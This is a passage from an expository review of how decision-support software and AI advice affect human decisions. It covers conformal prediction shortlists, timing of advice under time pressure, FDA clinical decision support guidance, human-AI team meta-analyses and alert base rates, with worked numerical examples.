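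Critiquing is one such form of help. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1999), in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, tested it with blood-bank staff, who must identify antibodies in a patient's blood before a transfusion. The software tracked each person's steps and flagged skipped checks and conclusions that conflicted with the evidence. People who received these critiques made far fewer errors than those who did not, and the critiques helped even in a case that the software's rules did not fully cover. This is probably because the person had already worked through the data, so a gap in the software's knowledge left them no worse off than working alone.

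However, software can critique a user's plan only if the user has time to make one and the software has access to it. Blood-bank staff already recorded each step on screen, but a fire commander's plan may exist only as a few shouted orders.

### Shortlists that admit doubt

A fixed list of three options is often too long for an easy case and too short for a hard one. A prediction set is a shortlist built to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, and its length varies with the case. Conformal prediction, the usual method, can produce such a list from the output of almost any predictive model. For example, a hospital with a model that gives a probability to each possible diagnosis could use this method to produce lists designed to omit the right diagnosis in no more than 10% of cases.

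1. Collect 99 past cases in which the right diagnosis is known and which nobody used to train the model. These are the calibration cases.
2. Run the model on each case and give the right diagnosis a score, equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave it. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
3. Put the 99 scores in order and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
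4. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way and show each one whose score is at or below the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the list contains every diagnosis to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15%. For one patient with chest pain, the result might be as follows.

| Diagnosis | Model's probability | Score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.46 | 0.54 | Yes |
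| Acid reflux | 0.28 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Muscle strain | 0.17 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Blood clot in the lung | 0.06 | 0.94 | No |
| Something else | 0.03 | 0.97 | No |

For another patient, the model might give heart disease a probability of 0.93, and the list would then contain only that.

The method assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier ones. The score of the new patient's right diagnosis is then equally likely to fall in any of 100 places among theirs, and in 90 of those places it is at or below the cut-off. In general, with n calibration cases and an error allowance α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method works even with a bad model, but the lists will be long.

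The 90% is an average over patients and over possible sets of calibration cases. With only 99 calibration cases, the true figure for a particular hospital could easily be 87% or 93%. The figure may also differ between groups of patients. If the list contains the right answer for 95% of common cases and 45% of rare ones, and rare cases make up a tenth of the total, the average is still 90%. The guarantee may no longer hold if the patient population changes.

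The method also treats all omissions as equally bad. In the example, it includes the muscle strain but leaves out the lung clot, which can kill. A designer could set a separate cut-off for each diagnosis or always show the dangerous ones, though this would make the lists longer.

### Should users have to choose from the list?

Designers can let users reject a software-generated shortlist or make them choose from it. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed making them choose. Users then don't have to judge when to trust the list, which people do poorly.

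The person's accuracy is then

P(right answer on the list) × P(person picks it, given that it is on the list).

Suppose an expert working alone is right 80% of the time. If the list contains the right answer in 90% of cases, the expert must pick it in at least 89% of those cases to do better than when working alone. A shorter list makes picking easier but leaves out the right answer more often, and if it contains the right answer only 80% of the time, the expert can't improve. Straitouri and colleagues therefore search for the error allowance that makes the expert most accurate, which need not be 10%.

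That study relied on a statistical model of how experts choose. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez then ran an experiment in which 2,751 people sorted blurred and distorted images into categories (*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, 2024). People who had to choose from the list of options were more accurate than people who could also choose something outside it.

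This result is evidence against letting the expert make the final decision, but the participants were members of the public labelling pictures, with a fixed set of possible answers. At the road-sign rescue, a fixed list that left out ladder belts would have ruled out the commander's solution. Restricting people's choices can also cause mistakes they wouldn't have made alone, when the right answer is missing from the list. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez later developed a way to limit the frequency of these mistakes, and found that stricter limits can reduce overall accuracy.

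Studies in which people could ignore the list have had mixed results. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more accurate with lists that varied in length than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. Part of the benefit may be that users can tell from a long list that the case is hard. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), another image-labelling experiment, found that variable-length lists were no better than a single suggestion or a fixed-length list for easy images, and sometimes worse. They had some advantage for images unlike those the model was trained on, especially when the lists were short.

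Straitouri and colleagues have since extended the idea from single answers to sequences of actions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a wildfire-fighting game. Those who chose from a narrowed set of actions did about 30% better than those who played unaided. They also did slightly better than the AI that narrowed the set, which itself did much better than unaided players. The players must therefore have contributed something that the AI lacked. However, this was a game whose rules the designers knew completely.

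### Designing for the cost of thinking

A list's length is only one of the things a designer can change. Software can also set a default, highlight a fact or suggest an alternative, and each affects how much thinking the user does. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2023), in *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents*, combine these choices in one calculation. They start from the resource-rational account of heuristics and look for the presentation d that maximises

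E[value of the option chosen | d] − E[cost of thinking | d].

A small example shows how this differs from displaying the most striking information. Suppose a user knows that option A is worth 5. Option B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and finding out which takes time and effort equivalent to 3. A user who checks will take B if it is worth 10 and A otherwise, for an average of 7.5, or 4.5 after subtracting that effort. Taking A without checking gives 5, so a sensible user won't check. If the display makes B's value easier to see, reducing the effort to 1, checking gives 6.5 and becomes worthwhile.

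A further option, C, is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. Its value is also uncertain, but highlighting it would waste space because C can never beat A. By this calculation, a display should make a fact easier to see only if the fact might change the decision.

Callaway and colleagues tested the approach in laboratory tasks where people paid a small amount to uncover each piece of information, so the researchers could see what each person considered. The model predicted the effects of defaults, suggestions and highlighting fairly well. People made better decisions when the researchers used the model, rather than simpler rules, to choose what to highlight or reveal.

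To apply this method to real work, a designer would need to know what users value, what they already believe and how much effort each check takes. The laboratory tasks supplied all three. In a hospital or a control room, the designer would have to estimate them, and an error could steer users away from a check they ought to make. The method could also be used to serve someone other than the user. For example, a seller could replace the buyer's benefit with the profit on each sale.

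### Telling people where to look

Software can alert people to an important decision and leave them to make it. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this kind of help with a direct recommendation in *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). About 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles, played full games. In some games, the software revealed the best move at certain critical moments (an action signal). In others, it indicated only that the moment was critical (an attention signal). In the rest, it gave no help.

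Both signals improved results. Action signals produced better moves at the critical moments, as expected from software that plays far better than any human, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide in the moves that followed. Players who received attention signals thought harder at the critical moment and played better afterwards.

Poulidis and colleagues call the decline after an action signal the "uncharted waters" effect. They argue that being told the move reduces a player's effort and interrupts their train of thought, which leaves them unprepared for what comes next. Alternatively, the best move may lead to a position the player would never have reached alone and doesn't understand. The longer thinking times fit this second explanation at least as well, since someone who had stopped trying would probably move faster.

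If unfamiliar positions are the problem, software could recommend moves that the player knows how to follow up. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, used records of online games to build models of how players of different strengths move and how well they then score. For each possible move a in a position s, they calculate

gain = Q(s, a) − V(s),

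where V is the result the player can expect if left alone, and Q is the result if they make move a and then carry on in their usual way.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a draw 0.5, and a club player has an expected score of 0.50 from the current position. The strongest move would raise that to 0.80 with perfect play afterwards, but only to 0.55 with the player's usual play. A simpler move would raise it to 0.70 with perfect play and 0.62 with the player's usual play. A chess engine would recommend the strongest move, which would gain this player 0.05. The new method would recommend the simpler move, which would gain 0.12.

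In an experiment with 20 players and 600 games, this kind of advice significantly improved the results of weaker and middling players. For strong players, it did about as well as the engine's best moves, as one would expect if strong players can follow up most good moves. The sample of players was small, and the calculation becomes less accurate as the software intervenes more often, because it assumes that the player will get no further help.

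In Poulidis and colleagues' study, attention signals gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of action signals but helped weaker players less. This fits the recognition-primed account, in which good first ideas depend on experience. Attention signals also take time to use, so Poulidis and colleagues favour action signals for urgent cases such as collision warnings.

An unaided player doesn't know which of 40 moves deserves the most thought. Attention signals provide that information, which the software found by calculating the best play. Less accurate software would sometimes flag the wrong moments, and players might then spend their time on moves that didn't matter.

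### Adding an explanation

A designer can keep a single recommendation and attach the reasons for it, hoping that users will then notice when the recommendation is wrong. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
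|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with an explanation, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with an explanation, against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the advice rather than the explanation. An effect of 0.52 means that a person given advice with an explanation will do better than a person given no help about 64 times in 100. An effect of 0.09 means that a person given both will do better than a person given only the advice about 52 or 53 times in 100.

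Even the small effect may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest, where it was not statistically significant. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero.

The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Haag compared explanations showing which facts counted most, explanations showing what would have to change for the software to answer differently, and explanations showing similar cases. Taken alone, the first kind had a small positive effect, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. Haag thinks an explanation has to suit the task, and that the same explanation could help in one task and mislead in another. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

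These studies measured accuracy but not how long people took. In an emergency, spending ten seconds reading an explanation that doesn't improve accuracy is a harmful delay, though it would do no harm in an office. The explanation may still be worth including for other reasons, such as letting an inquiry find out later why a doctor followed the advice.

### How a regulator draws the line

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide which forms of advice leave doctors enough room to judge for themselves. Under a law passed in 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals (Criterion 1), must work from ordinary medical information (Criterion 2), must support or provide recommendations (Criterion 3), and must let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations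 (Criterion 4). Software that fails any of these is a device, and its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it.

The FDA's 2022 guidance, which Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* reproduces, treated the number of options as a test under Criterion 3. Software could pass if it gave a list of treatments, ranked or unranked, but failed if it gave one specific treatment or diagnosis. The FDA cited automation bias, arguing that people are more likely to accept a single output without considering other information.

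Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports that critics said this forced developers to invent options even where clinical guidelines clearly recommended one. The research on lists supports part of their complaint. A second option that no doctor should choose takes time to read, and a doctor who stops at the first acceptable treatment on a ranked list may never reach it. But the flight-planning experiments give the FDA good reason to worry about single recommendations.

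The FDA revised its position in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and replaced with an updated version on 29 January.

| Software that gives | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A list of options, ranked or not | Can pass Criterion 3 | Can pass Criterion 3 |
| One specific recommendation | Fails Criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
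| Advice for a time-critical decision | Fails Criteria 3 and 4 | Fails Criterion 4 |

The FDA has changed how it treats single recommendations, but it did so by choosing not to enforce a rule that it has kept. For example, software may now recommend one antibiotic for the doctor to consider, based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The National Law Review points out that the FDA has not said how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. That could be hard to establish, because doctors often disagree about treatment.

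For time-critical decisions, the change makes almost no practical difference. The 2022 guidance already excluded software for these decisions under both criteria, and failing one is enough. The FDA reasons that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. In its examples, software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the new policy, but software that predicts the same trouble within the next 24 hours can't. Software that suggests a course of care for chronic back pain can also benefit, but software that does so for back pain after an accident, which may need immediate treatment, can't.

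The FDA applies the same reasoning to some signals that only draw attention. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list an alarm for possible stroke or sepsis as a device, even though a doctor still has to decide what to do about it. This is sensible for emergencies, because if the user can't check the advice in time, someone should check the software before it goes on sale, as engineers did for the airliner's collision-avoidance system. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not defined "time critical", so a developer whose users have an hour to decide can't be sure whether that counts.

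When there is more time, the FDA relies on the doctor's ability to review the advice. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in studies. The 2026 version adds that they should put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader. Haag's results are a reason to doubt that explanations alone will help doctors catch many errors. Some of the FDA's recommendations are more promising. For example, a warning that an expected test result is missing gives doctors something specific to check.

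In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the agency's discussion paper assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, which represents businesses that make and use such devices, supports this approach and notes that the devices range from tools that inform patients to systems that can start clinical orders themselves. When a system places the order, whether the doctor has a chance to stop the order matters more than how many options the system shows.

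## Giving advice under time pressure

People with a deadline look at less of the available information, keep less of it in mind and stop searching sooner. If there is advice on the screen, they are also likely to start from it, and their final answer tends to stay close to it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect, called anchoring, in 1974, and proposed that people adjust away from the first figure they see but usually stop too soon.

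Adjusting takes time, so a deadline should make anchoring stronger. Suppose a pathologist working alone would estimate that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, software estimates 40%, and the pathologist would settle on 30% given plenty of time to weigh both. If every five seconds of thought halves the remaining distance to 30%, a pathologist who starts from the software's figure reaches 35% after five seconds, and one who starts from their own figure reaches 25%. After fifteen seconds, the two answers are about 31% and 29%. Whether the pathologist sees the software's estimate before or after forming their own therefore matters much more when time is short.

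### What a few extra seconds are worth

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people are less influenced by advice when they have more time. The researchers asked 47 online crowdworkers to use ten facts, such as absences and past failures, to predict whether students would pass a class. After 15 practice cases, each person judged 36 more with an AI's prediction shown from the start. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and could not move on early. In eight cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction to see whether people would notice.

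Participants rejected these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time under every limit, so the extra time helped them reject bad advice without making them disagree more overall. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per second. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but only 58% of the predictions they saw in the test were right, so some of their agreement may reflect trust in the 85% figure.

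The value of the extra seconds depends on how often the advice is wrong. Giving 15 more seconds to each of 100 cases takes 25 minutes. If the AI is wrong in 10 of them, and its errors are as easy to spot as the eight false predictions, the extra time produces about two more correct answers. If it is wrong in 40, the gain is nearly eight. A designer with limited time to allocate should therefore give it to the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong.

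In a study of 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues tested giving people more time when the AI's confidence was low. One group had 25 seconds when confidence was low and 10 when it was high, while another had 17.5 seconds for every case. The two groups' overall accuracy was almost the same, at 61.0% and 61.5%. A third group had the varied times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low. Its accuracy was 61.9%, the same as that of people who worked without the AI.

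The groups differed in the cases where the AI was both unsure and wrong. People who had varied times and saw the confidence label got 43.8% of these right, compared with 37.5% for those who had varied times but no label and about 36% for those with equal times. The label seems to have helped more than the varied times, but no group saw it without them, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Even with 25 seconds and a warning that the AI was unsure, people who saw its advice did much worse than those working without it, who got 61.8% of the same cases right.

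Varying the time also lowered agreement with the AI's high-confidence predictions among people who saw no label. They had only 10 seconds for these cases and agreed with the AI in 84% of them, compared with 88% for people given equal time for every case. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these participants came to distrust the AI because they got a long look only at its weakest predictions.

### Time before the advice and time after it

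In those experiments, a single time limit covered both studying the case and weighing the advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, timed the two separately. People studied a case and gave a first answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. Shortening the first period had different effects in different tasks. In the second period, people followed the AI more often when they had longer to decide, though they generally kept their first answers.

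Anchoring can explain both this result and the seemingly opposite one from Rastogi and colleagues. People have to think to move away from their starting point, so a deadline keeps them close to the advice if they see it first, or to their own answer if they have already given one. A designer can't predict whether a deadline will make users rely too much on software without knowing whether they see its advice before or after answering.

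*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that people are less likely to follow advice blindly when they have enough time to consider it. The result from Cao and colleagues suggests that extra time can also lead people to accept advice they would otherwise have ignored, which is an improvement if the advice is good.

The experiment in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) is harder to fit into this account. Its 302 crowdworkers decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict, and then confirmed or changed their answer. People working alone do little better than chance at this task, and the researchers chose reviews so that the AI was correct on half of them. Each person judged eight reviews for a bonus of 50 cents per correct answer, eight with the same bonus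 plus a penalty of 80 cents per mistake, and eight with the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds.

The time limit slightly reduced accuracy. People became less likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI contradicted it, even though they had answered before seeing the advice. Their first answers may have been too close to guesses to anchor them much. Haduong and Smith think that participants rushed and relied on the AI, and one participant admitted to going along with it. But people who rely on an AI should also accept its correct advice more often, and participants who saw explanations with the advice did so less often under the time limit. It seems more likely that they had become worse at telling good advice from bad.

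They also hurried more than they needed to. Without a time limit, people took about 30 seconds per review, so a 30-second limit should not have rushed the average participant. With the countdown on the screen, they took about 20. Displaying a countdown may therefore take away more thinking time than the deadline does. The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but their accuracy barely changed, because extra time is of little use to people who don't know what to look for.

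### How experts respond

The behaviour of crowdworkers sorting hotel reviews doesn't reliably predict how professionals will behave. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, the experts worked under time pressure on half the images. The percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing, a common method, requires at least 25%.

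The AI's estimates made the experts more accurate on average and offset some of the harm from time pressure. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates (roughly 40 of 560), an expert who had been on the right side of 25% when working alone moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was. These reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

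Researchers measure how far advice moves someone with the formula

weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (advice − own estimate).

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees an estimate of 40% and revises to 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is about 0.3 in most experiments, according to earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues review, and it was 0.54 among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI. In a related statistical model, the pathologists' final estimates depended almost as much on the AI's estimate as on their own first estimate. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, but it remained slightly smaller than that of the pathologists' first estimates.

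Giving equal weight to two independent estimates of similar quality is usually sensible, so these weights do not necessarily indicate bias. But the AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, and the experts could not reliably tell which were which. Experts with more experience, and those who had felt more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less.

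The 7% figure probably overstates the harm the advice did. Every expert worked alone first, and none did a second round alone for comparison. Pathologists often disagree about these percentages, and the same pathologist may well give different answers after looking at an image twice. Some estimates near 25% would therefore have crossed that threshold without any advice.

Greater reliance on an aid can also improve performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes 2009 work by Rice and Keller on people working with a highly reliable aid. With plenty of time, people tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid would have alone. When they had to hurry, they tended to follow it and did at least as well as the aid. Rosbach and colleagues note that other studies have found less reliance under time pressure, so a designer should test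 how time pressure affects reliance in the task at hand.

### Choosing when to show the advice

A designer can show the advice at once, ask for the user's own answer first, wait for the user to request advice, or impose a delay. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared the first two. Members of the public played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by applying rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, an acceptable but inferior one in 20%, and a wrong one in 20%. An inferior medicine earned half a point, so the AI alone would have scored 70%.

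In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Some saw timers with a suggested limit of 60 seconds per case, but nothing happened if they ran over.

| | Score, without and with timers | Seconds per case, without and with timers | Flawed advice followed, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66%, 51% | 86, 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77%, 74% | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
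| Own answer first | 79%, 76% | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

Advice helped more under time pressure, because only the people without it got much worse. Whether people saw the advice before or after giving their own answer made little difference until they were timed. Under time pressure, those who saw the advice first worked 14 seconds faster than those who answered first, but they followed more of the AI's flawed recommendations. The two groups still scored about the same, presumably because the people who answered first also rejected some good recommendations, which cancelled most of the benefit of rejecting bad ones.

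Whether advice should come before or after a person's own answer depends on how useful the saved time is. With timers, people who saw the advice first earned about 1.08 points per minute, and those who answered first earned 0.83. In a clinic with a long queue, a 30% difference could affect how many patients a doctor sees. For a single patient who needs a decision within two minutes, both orders are fast enough, so finishing early has no benefit.

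The averages also hide differences between people. Those who often followed flawed advice in the first ten minutes tended to keep doing so in the next ten. Swaroop and colleagues found that, in a version of the experiment that mixed the two orders, these people scored 55% on hard cases under time pressure when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. Other participants scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first. Software could therefore ask only its most compliant users to answer first, and only in hard cases. However, this was an exploratory analysis of small groups, and the software would need to identify hard cases. The researchers knew which cases were hard because they had written the puzzles.

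Changing the form of help from case to case can itself alter behaviour. Without timers, people who saw advice first in only some cases relied on it more than people who always had it. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, a timer appeared or disappeared every five minutes, and participants tended to keep up the faster pace of the timed periods after it disappeared.

Asking for an answer first is an example of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such steps with AI advice in 2021. Swaroop and colleagues report that answering first reduced overreliance in that study, and that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. But an expert who has already worked through a case may pay less attention to the advice, even when it is right.

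Showing advice only on request takes no time from users who don't need it. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied people who matched missiles to missions and could call on an automated planner. Participants used the planner more often when time ran short, but how they solved the problem did not detectably change. Advice on request depends on the user feeling unsure, so it can miss people who are confident but wrong.

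An enforced delay can come before the advice, to give the user time to form a view, or after it, to slow down acceptance. The first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues gives some idea of what a delay after the advice can achieve, since participants had to wait until the time ran out with the advice in front of them. Fifteen more seconds increased the rejection of false advice by 19 points. Both kinds of delay use up some of the available time, though, and a pilot with five seconds to start a climb has no time for either and has to see the advice before forming a view.

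Experiments with paid volunteers reveal little about whether professionals will put up with a forced step. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians in the United States about possible uses of AI between the emergency call and the handover at the hospital. The clinicians worried about unreliable technology, interruptions to their work, software that misses the context, and losing their professional autonomy. Interviews can't show how advice would affect their decisions, but these suggest that an ambulance crew might react badly to a screen that made them wait. Hou and colleagues also cite research in which health workers often ignored tools they found slow or cumbersome.

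The content of the advice may matter as much as its timing. Hou and colleagues also describe a simulated cardiac emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but performed worse overall, communicated less well and remembered less of the case. Advice to carry out a familiar step should therefore be easier to use in an emergency than advice that requires working out a new plan.

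### Do people and AI do better together?

All these arrangements assume that a person with advice will decide better than the person or the AI would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (95% interval for g from −0.39 to −0.07).

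When the law or safety requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with people alone. The stricter comparison, with whichever of the person or the AI does better alone, matters if a designer could also let the AI decide alone. This test is hard to pass because the researchers picked the better of the two after seeing the results. When the two are about equally good, chance tends to push the higher measured score above its true level.

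The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. Both patterns appeared in one research group's experiments, which used the same design. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

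Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it, though they did not test this explanation directly. This ability would matter a great deal, because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied. AI has improved considerably since the last of these experiments, so more tasks are now likely to resemble the hotel reviews, where the person's involvement lowered accuracy.

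The results also varied widely, and the analysis could only partly explain why. It did not examine time pressure. Combinations did worse in tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27) than in tasks where they created something, such as text or an image (+0.19, although this average could be due to chance). Most decisions in this field are choices between fixed options.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these experiments gave people little chance to learn how good the AI was. They re-examined all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, and participants got no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

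| Conditions in the experiment | Number of results | Difference from the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| No outcome feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and outcome feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The evidence that feedback helps is tentative. The analysis found an 84% probability that combinations did better in studies with feedback, but none of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. The difference is clearer where the AI explained its answers, but that comparison includes only 24 results with feedback. Explanations may help only people who have seen which kinds tend to accompany wrong answers, which could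 be one reason they add so little in most experiments.

If the reanalysis is right, the figure of −0.23 describes people new to an AI better than it describes a nurse who has used one for a year and seen how the patients fared. People under time pressure most need this knowledge of how the AI's advice turns out, because they can't check each piece of advice as it arrives, but they are unlikely to gain it during an emergency. Designers can supply the feedback in simulator training, or by sending users the outcomes of their cases afterwards along with what the software advised.

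### Keeping the judgements separate

Another way to avoid anchoring is to hide the AI's answer from the people making the decision. The hybrid confirmation tree, the tiebreaking procedure that Berger and colleagues compared with AI advice, does this. A second person is needed only when the first person and the AI disagree. The people only have to be good at the task itself and don't have to decide whether to trust the AI.

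For a question with two possible answers, let p be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI. If all three make their errors independently, the accuracy of the tree is

pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap.

The first term covers the cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two terms cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. If each person is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, 100 cases turn out as follows.

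| First person | AI | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | 72 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 6.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | 14.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 92.8 |

The tree is right in about 93 cases, compared with 90 for the AI alone and 80 for one person. It can't correct the two cases where the first person and the AI make the same mistake, because nobody looks at those again. It also stops being worthwhile if the AI is good enough. The formula implies that the tree beats the AI alone only when

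(p / (1 − p))² > a / (1 − a).

When people are right 80% of the time, the tree makes things worse if the AI is more than about 94% accurate. When people are right 70% of the time, that threshold drops to about 84%.

Errors are seldom independent in practice, because some cases, such as blurred images, are hard for everyone. If the second person always gave the same answer as the first, the tree would be only as accurate as one person, at 80%. In Berger and colleagues' data, the tiebreakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% when it was wrong. These figures would be equal if errors were independent, so the gap suggests that cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too.

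With those two rates, the tree's accuracy in the example falls to about 88.5%, slightly below that of the AI alone. A single person who used the AI's advice as people in the datasets did would be right about 84.5% of the time. These estimates are rough, because the rates come from tasks in which the AI was right 77% of the time on average. But they show why the tree can be more accurate than a person advised by the AI and still less accurate than a very accurate AI deciding alone.

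The tree's accuracy depends on how skilled the two people are, not on which of them judges first, because the final answer is always the majority of the three judgements. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues divided them into three groups by skill. When someone from the top group broke the ties, the tree beat AI advice by 17 percentage points if the first judge came from the bottom group and by 5.6 if the first judge came from the top group. When someone from the bottom group broke the ties, the tree did one to three points worse than advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and call on a senior doctor only for disagreements.

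In the example, 26 cases in 100 need a second person. If each judgement takes a minute, the average case takes about 76 seconds, but a disputed case takes two minutes plus the time needed to find someone. Berger and colleagues recombined judgements that people had already made, so they could not measure this delay or test whether a senior doctor who sees only disputed cases judges them differently.

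With a time limit of 90 seconds, the second opinion would arrive too late in all 26 disputed cases. Having two people judge each case simultaneously would solve this but require 100 second opinions instead of 26. Otherwise, the designer has to decide in advance whose answer stands when a second opinion can't arrive in time. In this example, it should be the AI's, because the AI is right in 18 of the 26 disputed cases.

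## Deciding when to interrupt: alerts and approval requests

The software in the previous experiments gave advice on every case. Much other software interrupts only when something looks wrong. An alert warns a person about a possible problem, such as a drug to which the patient may be allergic. In an approval request, an agent pauses to ask a person to allow or refuse an action. Both depend on the person paying attention at the right moment, and earlier interruptions can make that less likely.

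### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector raises an alert for 95% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 cases, we would expect these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts are real, which is fewer than 2 in 100. Safe cases outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a low error rate on safe cases produces far more false alerts than real ones. If b is the share of cases that are dangerous (the base rate), s the share of dangerous cases that trigger an alert, and f the share of safe cases that do, then

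P(danger, given an alert) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

If one case in ten were dangerous, about 68 in 100 alerts from the same detector would be real. Designers usually can't change the base rate, so they have to reduce false alarms. At the original base rate, fewer than 2 alerts in 100 would be real even if the detector caught every dangerous case, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1% would make half of the alerts real.

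### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

If each alert takes 30 seconds to check, working through all 5,090 takes about 42 hours and finds one danger for every 27 minutes of checking. That is time well spent if the danger is a fatal reaction, but probably not if it is a mild rash and other patients are waiting. Checking is worthwhile when

P(danger, given an alert) × harm that checking would prevent > cost of checking.

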